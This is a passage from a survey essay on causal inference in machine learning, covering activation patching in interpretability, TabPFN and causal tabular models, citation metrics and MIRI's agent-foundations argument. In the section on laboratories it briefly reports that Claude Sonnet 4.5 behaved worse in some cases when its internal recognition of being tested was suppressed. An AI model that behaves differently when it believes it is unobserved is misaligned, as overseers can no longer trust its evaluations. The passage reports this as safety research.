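Noising and denoising, two procedures both called activation patching, can rank attention heads very differently. In the experiments, the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, was 0.996 on a grammar task whose prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. In GPT-2 small, it was about 0.51 on two tasks whose prompts differed more. One of these tasks asks the model to complete a span of years with a later year, and there the correlation fell to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. A researcher picking the most important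 heads in that case would get almost unrelated lists from the two procedures.

Researchers often check their methods on small networks compiled from known programs, so that they know the right answer. These tests had hidden the problem because the interaction was practically zero everywhere in 99 of 129 such networks.

### The heads that patching missed

The circuit study by Wang and colleagues can be used to check the theory. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences like "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Ann", and identified 26 attention heads that are mostly responsible for the model's answer. "Name movers" copy the right name to the output. The team also found "backup name movers", which matter mainly once the name movers have been disabled. They discovered the backups by disabling whole groups of heads, which is too slow for large models.

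Vaidyanathan and colleagues reran the task on 1,000 pairs of prompts, with no name repeated in the corrupted prompts. The table shows how much each head contributes to the difference in score between the right name and the wrong one, with its rank among all 144 heads in brackets.

| Head | Role | Denoising (PIE) | Interaction | Noising (NIE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.58 (1st) | −2.28 | 0.29 (12th) |
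| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.09 (2nd) | −1.56 | −0.47 (142nd) |
| L10H10 | Backup | 0.48 (4th) | −0.37 | 0.11 (20th) |
| L9H0 | Backup | 0.08 (12th) | −0.10 | −0.02 (128th) |
| L5H5 | Finds repeated patterns | 0.02 (19th) | +1.06 | 1.08 (2nd) |
| L3H0 | Detects repeated names | 0.00 (63rd) | +0.54 | 0.54 (5th) |

Noising ranks the second most important name mover near the bottom, as if it were harmful. It also lowers the four backup heads that most resemble name movers from ranks between 4th and 12th to ranks between 15th and 128th. Noising understates the importance of all five heads because of negative interaction, meaning that each contributes less when the rest of the network is working normally.

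Switching to denoising only changes which heads the method misses. Nine heads detect repeated names or help detect them. Noising ranks all nine in the top 26, but denoising ranks only one there, because restoring any of them alone has almost no effect.

The explanation of the backup heads is incomplete. Disabling the name movers barely changes the noising scores of three of the four heads, though those scores should rise if a negative interaction meant that a head was standing in for the name movers. Some other backup heads do respond, and one goes from lowering the score by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. A head's interaction score can therefore indicate that its rank is unreliable, but identifying the heads it interacts with still requires disabling heads in combination.

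Groups of heads interact too. Disabling the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the score by 4.75, but disabling all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is working and push towards the wrong name when it is disabled.

In causal theory, Pearl's 2001 paper had already implied that the two directions of patching can give different answers, and VanderWeele published the decomposition in 2013. *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) illustrates mediated interaction with clownfish, which are all born male. In a group of males, one changes sex and becomes female, but she has no offspring unless males are still present. The males' effect on offspring passes through the female and also depends on the males' presence, so it is entirely mediated interaction. Vig and colleagues noted in 2020 that their effects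 would add up to the total effect only if a no-interaction condition held.

Interpretability researchers had for years mistakenly read a noising score as a component's own contribution, and known theory thus exposed the error. Lieberum and colleagues had already suspected that backup behaviour was distorting their results, and two other researchers had explained in 2024 why noising and denoising can disagree. Mediation theory supplied a general formula and a way to measure the problem, so its contribution counts as machinery. Much of the credit belongs to epidemiologists such as Robins, Greenland and VanderWeele, although the proof also uses work on path-specific effects by Pearl and two colleagues.

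### Redundant causes, broken chains and failed predictions

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, had already argued that interpretability researchers assumed a counterfactual view of causation and inherited its known flaws. When two causes are each sufficient for an effect, removing only one doesn't change the effect, so a test that removes one at a time misses both. Philosophers have discussed this problem for decades. The 2026 paper, which Mueller coauthored, measures how much such redundancy matters in practice.

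Counterfactual dependence is also not transitive. In an example that Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the hiker would have survived without the boulder. A method that keeps only components with a measurable effect on the final output can therefore miss the early steps of a computation.

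Mueller found a case in Pythia, a small open model. An earlier study of how the model continues numbered lists had found a component that represents "the next item", but nothing leading into it. When Mueller measured effects on that component instead of on the model's output, a chain appeared, running from detectors of single numbers to detectors of number sequences and then to detectors of increasing sequences. Keeping such local links makes the graph much larger, and it may become too complicated to understand.

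There is also evidence against using causal tracing to choose which layer to edit, its most practical use. Meng and colleagues had taken the success of their edits as support for their tracing results. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues compared the two layer by layer and found that a large tracing effect did not predict where an edit would work. Edits often succeeded in layers where the tracing effect was small. The choice of layer predicted success well, and adding the tracing result barely improved the prediction. Tracing may still correctly describe how information flows through the model when it recalls a fact.

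### Use by leading laboratories

Leading AI companies intervene on their own models' activations. In a 2025 Anthropic study, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. OpenAI reported the same year that it could make GPT-4o's answers more or less malicious by turning one internal feature up or down. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations linked to recognizing a test to see whether it would behave worse, and in some cases it did.

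These experiments follow the logic of the do-operator, and the Texas experiment closely resembles an interchange intervention. Most of them don't calculate an indirect effect, because the researchers choose the activation's value themselves or reduce it. None of the three accounts describes such an experiment as the main basis for a decision to release or withhold a model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe patching and its variants as the field's standard tools in 2026, but their tests used open models. Companies publish too little to show how often they patch their newest systems or whether they check for interactions.

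## 2022 to 2026: table-prediction models trained on random causal models

Interpretability researchers treat a trained network as an SCM, while other researchers use SCMs to generate the data a network trains on.

These models predict one column of a table from the others, such as whether a customer will cancel a subscription. For about 20 years the best tools for this job were boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. An analyst has to train and tune them again for every table. For *TabPFN*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2022) instead trained a transformer (the kind of network behind language models) once, on about nine million invented tables. Given a real table with some labels missing, TabPFN fills them in with a single pass through the network, without further training.

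### How to invent a table

Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, describe a later version of the generator. For each table, it follows these steps:

1. Choose the number of rows and columns and the difficulty at random.
2. Draw a random causal graph.
3. Give each arrow a random function, such as a small neural network, a decision tree or a rule that turns numbers into categories.
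4. For each row, draw random numbers for the variables that have no causes and push them along the arrows, adding noise at each one.
5. Pick some variables at random as features and one as the target, and leave the rest out of the table.
6. Distort some columns and delete some values to imitate real data.

Suppose the graph is A → B → C, with B = 2A + noise and C = B² + noise. If A is 0.5 and the noise terms are 0.2 and −0.04, then B is 1.2 and C is 1.4. If the generator picks A and C as features and B as the target, the network must learn to predict 1.2 from 0.5 and 1.4. A is a cause of the target, and C is an effect. To turn this into a classification problem, the generator cuts the target's range at random points, so that "above 1" might become one class.

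The training then hides the targets of some rows and penalizes the network by −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the hidden value. The lowest possible average penalty comes from the Bayesian prediction

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D) dφ

where D is the labelled rows and φ is an SCM that might have produced them. In words, every possible SCM makes a prediction, and each counts in proportion to how probable it is given the data.

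For example, suppose a generator makes only two kinds of table, equally often, each with two yes-or-no features. In one kind the label agrees with the first feature 90% of the time, and in the other it agrees with the second feature 90% of the time. A new table has two labelled rows in which the features disagree, and both labels agree with the first feature. That is 81 times as likely under the first kind (0.9² against 0.1²), so the probability that the table is of the first kind is 98.8%. If a third row has "yes" for the first feature and "no" for the second, the chance that its label is "yes" is 0.988 × 0.9 + 0.012 × 0.1, or 89%. TabPFN learns to approximate this calculation from millions of examples.

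The argument is about tables from the generator. It applies to a bank's records only if they resemble those tables, so researchers have to test whether the method works on real data.

### Results against boosted trees

On 30 small public datasets, the 2022 version of TabPFN had an average ROC-AUC of 0.894. For a yes-or-no label, ROC-AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Three boosted-tree programs, each tuned for about an hour per dataset, averaged between 0.884 and 0.891, while TabPFN needed less than a second on a graphics processor. TabPFN was weaker on tables with categories or missing values, and it could handle only about 1,000 training rows.

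The 2025 version of TabPFN was trained on about 100 million synthetic tables and could handle tables with up to 10,000 rows. Hollmann and colleagues tested it on 29 classification datasets, rescaling the scores so that the best method on each dataset got 1 and the worst got 0. After tuning, TabPFN averaged 0.952 and CatBoost, a leading boosted-tree program, averaged 0.822. Rescaling can make small differences in accuracy look large, but TabPFN also won on most of the datasets.

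Several groups now build such models. *FTFM* (Grabocka, 2026) ranked five of them on the 38 classification datasets of TabArena, a public benchmark. Google's TabFM was clearly ahead, and the newest TabPFN came fourth. A harder benchmark, BeyondArena, includes larger tables and data that change over time. The table shows Elo ratings, which are calculated from head-to-head results as in chess, with each method's rank among 29 in brackets. RealMLP is an ordinary neural network that trains on each dataset separately.

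| Kind of table | Datasets | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost, tuned | RealMLP, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 39 | 1366 (2nd) | 1233 (9th) | 1287 (5th) |
| Small | 26 | 1408 (2nd) | 1196 (7th) | 1270 (5th) |
| Medium | 20 | 1201 (2nd) | 1180 (3rd) | 1201 (1st) |
| Large | 13 | 912 (16th) | 1237 (5th) | 1285 (1st) |
| Changing over time | 10 | 1051 (9th) | 1145 (4th) | 1184 (1st) |
| All | 98 | 1264 (2nd) | 1192 (7th) | 1241 (3rd) |

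Grabocka's own model, FTFM, came first overall but 17th on large tables. So in late 2026 the pretrained models lead on small tables, and conventional methods still lead on large ones.

Small tables are common in medicine. *In-hospital testing of NIVPredict* describes a tool that uses TabPFN to predict how patients with acute respiratory failure will respond to breathing support through a mask. Its developers chose TabPFN because critical-care studies usually produce small or medium-sized datasets. TabPFN's advantage on small tables may not be general even in medicine, since another study found, in the words of its title, that *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*.

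### Does the generator need to be causal?

TabPFN's generator never sets a variable by intervention, and the network never receives the graph as input. Hollmann and colleagues place their work on "rung 1.5" of Pearl's three-rung ladder of causation, because TabPFN predicts from associations but they assume that structural causal models describe well how tabular data is generated.

The network also cannot distinguish between graphs that produce the same data, such as the two diagrams of the grey printer icon, so exchanging one for the other would not change the training. The graph can still matter because it produces tables whose columns are related through shared causes and whose targets may be causes or effects of the features. Real tables probably have these properties because causal processes produced them.

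The original paper offers some evidence that this helps. Half of the 2022 version's tables came from SCMs and half from an older generator, which feeds random inputs through a random neural network and uses the output as the target. In an ablation, Hollmann and colleagues compared the older generator alone with the mixture and concluded that the SCMs were a strong addition. But the generators differ in many ways besides the causal graph, including how their features relate to one another.

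Zhang, Maddix and colleagues (2025) at Amazon made a more direct comparison in *MITRA*. They trained separate models on tables from SCMs and on tables from five generators based on decision trees. A tree generator draws the features from a simple distribution and computes the target with random or randomly trained trees, so it needs no graph connecting the features. On real datasets, the SCM-trained model averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.857, and the tree-trained models averaged between 0.831 and 0.849. SCMs were the best single source, but the best tree generator achieved 98% of their improvement over guessing. Mixing SCMs with two kinds of tree generator raised the score to 0.870, and the final Mitra model is trained on such a mixture.

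*Shaping the Prior* (Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) changed only the generator of the invented tables, keeping the network, the training method and the number of tables fixed. The basic version used five kinds of mechanism, including neural networks, decision trees and equations with time lags, but only one kind in each table. The "hybrid" version mixed several kinds within one graph. Other versions added either realistic flaws, such as extreme values, missing entries and wrong labels, or hidden confounders and misleading features whose link to the target weakens or reverses in the test rows.

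| Generator | ROC-AUC, TabArena | ROC-AUC, OpenML-CC18 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.788 | 0.741 |
| Hybrid | 0.834 | 0.823 |
| Basic, with strong realistic flaws | 0.832 | 0.813 |
| Basic, with confounders and shifts | 0.801 | 0.781 |

Bouadi and colleagues conclude that diversity of mechanisms matters most. In their results, however, realistic flaws, which have nothing to do with causes, gave almost the same gain on TabArena. Confounders and shifts, which are closest to the concerns of causal inference, gave the smallest gain, and adding them to the more diverse mechanisms lowered the scores. Bouadi and colleagues argue that confounders and shifts should help mainly when new data differ from old, which these benchmarks hardly test.

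The experiment cannot show whether a causal generator is necessary, because every generator it tested counts as an SCM. It was also very small, with 40,000 invented tables per generator. At that scale, TabPFN's original generator scored only 0.576 on TabArena, little better than guessing, although a full-sized model trained on similar tables had beaten boosted trees. The ranking of generators could change with more training.

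Newer models give mixed evidence on whether training only on tables from SCMs is enough. Xiaomi (2026) trained its TabLDM model only on such tables, and the model came second on TabArena's regression tasks and fourth overall. Its generator discards any graph in which the features and the target have no common ancestor, and any table on which a standard tree method can't reliably beat a constant guess. Grabocka switched to an equal mixture of synthetic and real tables after the first stage of training. The average error on TabArena fell from 0.169 to 0.162, but the tables also became larger at that point, so the real data may not explain the improvement.

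TabPFN earns the grade of concept. SCMs may have given its designers a useful generator that they might not otherwise have built. They cite Pearl and say they based the generator on SCMs because columns in real tables often have causal relationships. A more sceptical view is that any rich random program would work, and the success of tree generators and realistic flaws supports this. The two views are hard to separate by experiment, because any program that computes each column from earlier columns and independent noise is an SCM by definition, even if its author didn't intend it to be one. The sceptical view seems closer to the truth about why the method works, though SCMs do seem to be how its designers found it. Either way, the influence is important because it reaches people who want good predictions and have no interest in causes.

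### Training on simulated interventions

A generator with a real SCM could also simulate interventions, so a network could learn to predict their results. Reuter, Dhir and colleagues (2026) found in *Use What You Know* that the existing generators for table prediction were not "natively causal" and did not directly support simulating interventions. Some commercial generators might, but their code is secret.

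*Do-PFN* (2025) used a simpler generator made for the purpose. Its training repeats three steps over millions of random SCMs. The generator produces an ordinary observational table, then applies the do-operator to one variable and records the outcome. The network sees the observational table and the value that the generator set, and has to predict the outcome. In the notation used above, it learns to approximate

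p(y | do(t), x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ with do(t)) p(φ | D) dφ

An analyst using the do-calculus first checks whether the effect is identifiable and stops if it isn't. Do-PFN always gives an estimate, averaging over the SCMs that could have produced the data. Reuter and colleagues illustrate the drawback with two variables, where Y = 0.25T + noise and all the noise is Gaussian. Nobody can tell from the data whether T causes Y or Y causes T, so a model of this kind gives each possibility half the weight. Setting T to 4 should make the average of Y 1, but the average would stay at 0 if Y caused T, so the model's average is 0.5. Its predictions are at least widely spread, so the user can see that the estimate is uncertain.

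This does not contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, because the generator supplies assumptions about which SCMs are common. Users who would never accept a causal graph drawn by a colleague may accept these assumptions without looking at any of the millions of random graphs behind them.

Do-PFN's developers tested it on synthetic data and on two real datasets whose causal graphs are widely agreed. Others have restricted the assumptions, using known identification results to choose their training data. CausalPFN is trained only on cases where back-door adjustment works, and CausalFM trains separate models for back-door, front-door and instrumental-variable problems.

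Reuter and colleagues let the user supply part of a causal graph. For any pair of variables, the user can specify that one affects the other, that it doesn't, or that the relationship is unknown. They tested this on RealCause, a benchmark whose scores can vary greatly with the random seed. The table shows the error in the estimated average effect, as a fraction of the true effect, for three models trained with the same generator.

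| Dataset | Ordinary prediction | Causal, no graph | Causal, partial graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHDP | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| ACIC | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| CPS | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| PSID | 1.03 | 0.98 | 1.09 |

Without a graph, the causal model did worse than ordinary prediction on two of the four datasets. RealCause data include every confounder, which favours ordinary prediction, but a user who knew that would not need to average over other possibilities. CausalPFN, whose training matches this situation exactly, did best overall. The partial graph helped on three datasets, and on the fourth after the team balanced the numbers of treated and untreated people. Accuracy fell quickly when the user supplied wrong arrows, and the model assumes no hidden variables.

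The same team drew 10,000 SCMs from their own generator, which resembles those used for table prediction, and compared setting a variable with observing it. A test that would flag about 5% of cases by chance detected a difference in only 12.64%. In most of these random graphs, the treatment and the outcome are almost unrelated, so a network trained on them gets little practice at the distinction it is supposed to learn.

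In September 2026, Gao, Reuter and colleagues added experimental data to the input in *CIDER-FM*. If nobody can randomize the treatment, an experiment on another variable may still rule out many of the possible SCMs. They compared CIDER-FM with a twin model that received the same number of rows, all observational. Their real-world test used a light box like the one in Gamella and colleagues' study. The models had to predict how setting the red light would change a sensor's reading, without data on the polarizers. The figures are mean squared errors.

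| Test | CIDER-FM | Observational twin | TabPFN (2025) | Bayesian linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, linear | 139 | 511 | 425 | 836 |
| Simulated, complex | 289 | 299 | 772 | 2,588 |
| Light box | 6,810 | 6,861 | 9,042 | 7,099 |

The experiments helped greatly in the linear simulations and hardly at all elsewhere. On the light box, CIDER-FM's error was less than 1% lower than its twin's, a difference well within the margin of error. It was 25% lower than TabPFN's but only 4% lower than linear regression's. The simulations had at most ten variables. Gao and colleagues say the next step is difficult scientific problems, such as predicting how interventions affect single cells.

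These causal models earn the grade of machinery because their training applies the do-operator to an SCM to produce every answer the network learns from. So far this influence is limited to research, while TabPFN, which takes much less from the theory, has been used in a hospital.

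## What citation counts and practitioner surveys measure

The TabPFN paper cites Pearl and builds its table generator around structural causal models, while the Chinchilla interpretability study credits the do-calculus without using its rules. A citation count doesn't distinguish between the two. Counts and surveys can still measure things that case studies can't, such as how much causal research there is and whether practitioners think they need it.

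Pearl's two best-known books, *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988) and *Causality* (2000), each have tens of thousands of citations on Google Scholar. The first is about Bayesian networks, so most of its citations are not evidence of causal theory's influence. Epidemiologists, economists, psychologists and philosophers cite the second, so its total doesn't measure its influence on machine learning.

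### Causal papers at the main conferences

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at three conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. For *The Case for Evaluating Causal Models Using Interventional Measures and Empirical Data* (2019), Gentzel, Garant and Jensen searched several conferences between 2014 and 2018 for paper titles containing "cause", "causal" or "causality". They kept the papers that described, proposed or evaluated an algorithm for causal modelling. The table divides their counts by the number of accepted papers, taken from *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) for NeurIPS and Paper Copilot's *ICML statistics* for ICML.

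| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 3 of 412 (0.7%) | 5 of 407 (1.2%) | 4 of 572 (0.7%) | 6 of 681 (0.9%) | 13 of 1,013 (1.3%) |
| ICML | 1 of 310 (0.3%) | 5 of 270 (1.9%) | 1 of 322 (0.3%) | 3 of 434 (0.7%) | 5 of 621 (0.8%) |

The number of causal papers at NeurIPS more than quadrupled, but the whole conference was growing, and the causal share stayed between 0.7% and 1.3%. At ICML the share was highest in 2015. The counts are so small that two or three more papers in any year would change the pattern.

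A title search also misses many relevant papers. *DAGs with NO TEARS* and *Counterfactual Fairness* both appeared at NeurIPS in these years, but neither title contains any of the three words. The true shares must be higher, though it is hard to guess by how much.

ICLR asks authors to choose a primary area for their paper, which avoids the problem with titles. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) reports 99 submissions in causal reasoning for the 2024 conference, compared with 654 in reinforcement learning. *The AI Review Lottery* (2024) counts 7,404 submissions that year, so the causal share was 1.3%. This method can miss papers that use causal inference in another area, since someone submitting a fairness paper built on an SCM would probably choose fairness as the primary area.

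Keyword counts put only a loose upper limit on the share of papers about causality. None of the eight most common keywords in Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* is about causality. The eighth appeared on 65 of 5,275 accepted papers, so no single causal keyword could have appeared on more than about 1.2%. But five of the eight are different ways of writing "large language model", used 584 times in total. Causal papers may be similarly split among "causal inference", "causal discovery" and other terms, so their total share could be several times higher.

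The conferences' lists of topics show a clearer change. In 2010 ICML sorted submissions by more than 60 keywords, including fuzzy learning systems and case-based reasoning, but had none for causality. By 2016 NeurIPS offered causality as a subject area, according to *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017). ICLR lists causal reasoning among its topics for 2027. Causality became a recognized but apparently small specialty in machine learning.

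The growth in papers is weak evidence about practice, partly because few of the papers tested what a practitioner would want to know. Of the 111 papers that Gentzel and colleagues collected, 91 reported an evaluation. Only six of those checked an algorithm's predictions about interventions against data from a real system. Most of the 91 used synthetic data, often generated by the researchers who designed the algorithm.

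### What a citation records

Studies that sort citations by purpose find that most citations matter little to the citing paper. In 2015 Marco Valenzuela and colleagues labelled 465 citations in computational linguistics and judged about 15% to be important, meaning that the new work used or extended the old. In 2019 Arman Cohan and colleagues sorted about 11,000 citations from computer science and medicine, classing 58% as background, 29% as uses of a method and 13% as comparisons of results.

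These figures can't be applied directly to citations of Pearl. His books are partly textbooks, which people often cite for a definition, so their share of background citations could well be higher. Even a citation for a method may not reach the machinery grade, because a researcher might cite *Causality* for the do-operator and then run an ordinary regression.

The search engine Semantic Scholar tries to identify important citations automatically. A program assigns its "highly influential" label, which grew out of Valenzuela's study, based on factors such as how often a paper mentions the earlier work and in which sections. *CAUSALCITE* (Kumar, Jin and colleagues, 2023) tested the label on 1,037 papers, using judgments from authors of later studies who had marked the works in their own reference lists that significantly influenced them. Raw citation counts matched these judgments 71% of the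 time, and counts of highly influential citations matched them 75% of the time.

The "highly influential" label did worse than raw citation counts on a second test, which used awards that conferences give to old papers with lasting impact. The correlation with winning such an award was 0.49 for raw citations but only 0.32 for highly influential ones. A measure that is better at finding what influenced one paper can therefore be worse at finding what influenced a field.

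### CausalCite

Kumar and colleagues' own measure, CausalCite, tries to estimate what would have happened to later papers if an earlier one had never existed. To score paper A's effect on a later paper B that cites it, the program does the following:

1. Collect papers from the same year as B that do not descend from A through any chain of citations.
2. Find up to ten of these whose titles and abstracts are most similar to B's.
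3. Average their citation counts on a logarithmic scale, giving more weight to closer matches.
4. Subtract that average from B's own citation count on the same scale.

If B has 1,000 citations and similar papers have about 100, the score is 3 − 2 = 1, which means that B has ten times as many citations. The paper that introduced the transformer has an average score of 0.77 across the papers that cite it, so those papers have about six times as many citations as their matches. CausalCite agreed with the authors' judgments 80% of the time and had a correlation of 0.64 with the awards, beating both of the other measures on both tests.

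CausalCite also applies causal theory. Kumar and colleagues drew a causal graph and used Pearl's distinctions to decide what to adjust for. They treated the year and topic of paper B as confounders. They deleted phrases such as "state-of-the-art" from the abstracts because paper A might have improved B's results, and adjusting for those results would hide part of A's effect. This is influence at the grade of concept, since they chose the variables by reasoning about the graph.

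The measure would work badly for Pearl for the same reason. If reading *Causality* leads someone to define fairness with a structural causal model, the definition will appear in their paper's abstract. Matching on abstracts then compares the paper with other papers on causal fairness, which removes the influence we want to measure.

The program may also have nothing to compare a later paper with. Almost every paper on causal graphs descends from Pearl's work through some chain of citations, so the program would have to exclude it from the comparison. When the program finds no close match, it sets the comparison to zero, which would credit Pearl with all of the later paper's success. It also measures success only by citations, so a paper that changed how a bank sets its prices but that few researchers cited would count for very little.

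### Measuring the impact of a whole topic

*A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact* (Ochiai and Matsuo, 2025) studied topics instead of single papers. It used difference-in-differences, a standard method in economics that compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated group over the same period. The method assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the treatment.

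Their main example was deep learning. They set the treatment date at 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and compared 2007–2011 with 2013–2017. The treated group was papers on neural networks, and the control group was other AI papers. They estimated that deep learning increased publications by 42% in computer vision and 35% in language processing, but by only 6% in general machine learning.

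These estimates are shaky. Ochiai and Matsuo found that in most fields the treated and control groups had not followed parallel trends before 2012. The treatment also affects the control group. If 100 researchers switch from writing about other methods to writing about neural networks, the treated group grows and the control group shrinks, so the estimated effect is large even though nobody has written an extra paper.

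Causal theory would be harder to study this way because it has no single starting date comparable to 2012. Machine-learning researchers adopted different parts of it at different times, so the choice of date would partly determine the answer.

### A more direct study

Reading the citations would work better. Researchers could draw a random sample of 400 machine-learning papers that cite Pearl and have two people independently grade each paper as mention, concept or machinery, checking the code where it is public. This would estimate the share at each grade to within about five percentage points. The graders could then ask the authors what they would have done without the theory. Kumar and colleagues' test data provided evidence on a simpler version of that question.

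A sample drawn from citations would miss people who used causal inference theory without citing it. An engineer who learned about confounding from a colleague might redesign a recommendation system to account for it and never publish anything. A study of the theory's influence would therefore also need a sample of widely used methods and products, chosen regardless of what their designers cite.

*How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) provides some of the groundwork with a dataset of citations sorted by type, covering machine learning, language processing and computer vision from 2019 to 2024. The evidence so far suggests caution about having a language model grade the citations. In *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Huang (2026) had five models rate how likely 2,000 ICLR papers were to disrupt their field, based on titles and abstracts. Agreement between pairs of models averaged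 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Grading one citation from the full text is easier, but someone would still have to check the results by hand.

### Causal graphs in health research

Health research is a useful comparison because reviewers have already done this kind of reading there. Epidemiologists began using causal graphs in the late 1990s, mainly to choose which variables to adjust for. *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders* (Tennant, Murray and colleagues, 2020) examined 234 health studies from 1999 to 2017 that reported using these graphs.

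| What the studies reported | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The graph itself | 144 | 62% |
| The variables the graph says to adjust for | 115 | 49% |
| Main results using exactly those variables | 95 | 41% |
| The causal effect they wanted to estimate | 48 | 21% |

Fewer than half of the studies clearly let the graph determine their main results. Some added or removed variables for other reasons, and 18% also used statistical criteria to choose them. Many of those that did not show a graph said little beyond having used one to "guide" the choice of variables. None reported checking whether the graph was consistent with the data, although a graph usually implies independences that researchers can test.

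The sample probably overstates careful use. Tennant and colleagues found the articles by searching for terms such as "causal diagram" in titles, abstracts and keywords, and for citations of DAGitty, a program for drawing and analysing causal graphs. Researchers who mention a graph in the abstract probably took it more seriously than those who mention it once in the methods section.

*Gaps in the usage and reporting of multiple imputation for incomplete data* covers 130 observational studies chosen for their causal questions. Of these, 31% presented a causal graph, though 82% named a set of variables to control for confounding. Nearly two-thirds of the studies came from two leading epidemiology journals, where causal graphs should be relatively familiar.

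More recent evidence is similar. Deng and Du (2026), in *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, compared 72 graphs from four top medical journals with the analyses the researchers ran. In 39 cases (54%), the researchers adjusted for different variables than the graph implied. In 19 cases they left out confounders shown in the graph, usually because the data were missing. In 23 cases they adjusted for extra variables, most of which the graph showed but not as confounders.

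Not all of these departures mean that researchers ignored the theory. Researchers learn something useful from a graph that identifies an unmeasured confounder, even if they can't adjust for it. Some extra variables are harmless, but those that are effects of the treatment are more worrying. Deng and Du did not measure how much the departures changed the studies' estimates.

In these reviews, only about two in five health researchers who said they had used a causal graph reported main results that clearly followed from it, so a mention can be a poor guide to actual use. Many machine-learning papers that cite Pearl don't claim to use a graph at all, so the share that use formal causal methods is probably lower.

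### What practitioners reported in 2020

Surveys can reach people who never publish. In spring 2020 Paul Hünermund, Jermain Kaminski and Carla Schmitt surveyed data scientists in industry around the world. Schmitt (2021), in *Causal Data Science in Practice*, gives these results, among others:

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Causal inference will become more important for data-driven decisions | 83% |
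| We run experiments to find causes and effects | 64% |
| Methods without experiments require many assumptions about the data | 51% |
| Causal inference is already important in our projects | 44% |
| Experiments are impossible in our domain | 40% |
| Existing software suits our purposes | 27% |

The 44% probably doesn't describe data scientists in general. Schmitt does not report how many people answered or how the team recruited them, and people who care about causal inference are more likely to fill in a survey about it. Suppose only 10% of data scientists use causal methods, but they are five times as likely as others to respond. Users would then make up 36% of the respondents. The organizers also promote causal methods in business, so if they recruited from their own contacts, the respondents would be unusually interested in the subject.

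Respondents could also have understood "causal inference" differently. If the percentages cover the same people, at least a fifth of them ran experiments to find causes but did not call causal inference important in their projects. They may have considered A/B tests ordinary product work and causal inference something more technical. However, the percentages may not cover the same people, since the 64% who ran experiments and the 40% who considered them impossible add up to more than 100%.

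The software that respondents named is better evidence of contact with Pearl's theory. The most prominent packages were DAGitty, causaleffect, CausalImpact, CausalML and DoWhy. DAGitty, causaleffect and DoWhy use a causal graph to work out whether and how an effect can be identified, so anyone who used them for this purpose was using the theory's methods. But CausalImpact and CausalML don't require a graph, and Schmitt gives no usage figure for any package.

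Schmitt's account of the obstacles seems more reliable than the headline figures, because respondents with a special interest in causal inference had little reason to exaggerate its difficulties. Most respondents said their organization lacked the necessary skills. More than a third found non-experimental methods hard to implement and explain. Respondents also said pure prediction still played a larger part in their daily work than causal inference.

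Interviews can explain such difficulties in more detail, but they are even less suited to measuring how common a method is. *Causalvis* (2023), which presents a tool for visualizing causal analyses, reports interviews with eight experts recruited through personal connections. All eight already used causal inference, and two helped develop software for it.

### Where the evidence agrees

Research papers and practitioners' survey answers both suggest that interest in causal inference was greater than its use. In a 2020 survey, almost twice as many respondents expected causal inference to become more important as said it was already important. In the years before, researchers had published a growing number of causal methods but seldom tested them on real interventions.

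Both groups also had difficulty checking estimated effects. Someone who trains a predictive model can test it on data withheld from training, but there is no equally simple check on an estimated effect. Schmitt lists the lack of an easy standard of evaluation among the reasons companies found causal methods difficult, and Gentzel and colleagues expected practitioners to remain sceptical until they saw accurate results on real systems. An A/B test provides its own check, which may be why it was the only causal method that most respondents used.

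## 2013 to 2026: causal inference as a precedent for foundational alignment theory

Some AI safety researchers have used the history of causal inference to argue for research that has no immediate application. The best-known version of this argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. In 2013 it began to focus on "agent foundations", the mathematics of how an ideal agent would reason, make choices and change its own program.

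### The argument of 2013

That November, MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013) set out an argument with four premises:

1. For centuries, philosophers asked how we can learn what causes what, and slowly made ideas such as probability and counterfactuals more precise.
2. In the 1990s, Pearl and others turned the question into mathematics and showed that data can sometimes reveal causes without an experiment.
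3. Engineers used the mathematics to write software that infers causal relations from a dataset in seconds.
4. The problems of building a safe AI can follow the same path from philosophy to mathematics to engineering.

MIRI added that people are "fairly skilled at turning math into feats of practical engineering" but much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics without leaving something out. Its example was Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction from the 1960s in which an ideal predictor considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far. The predictor weights a program of L bits by 2^(−L), so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. MIRI disagreed with some admirers of the theory who thought it solved the problem of induction, and warned that a similar mistake about a self-improving AI could be fatal.

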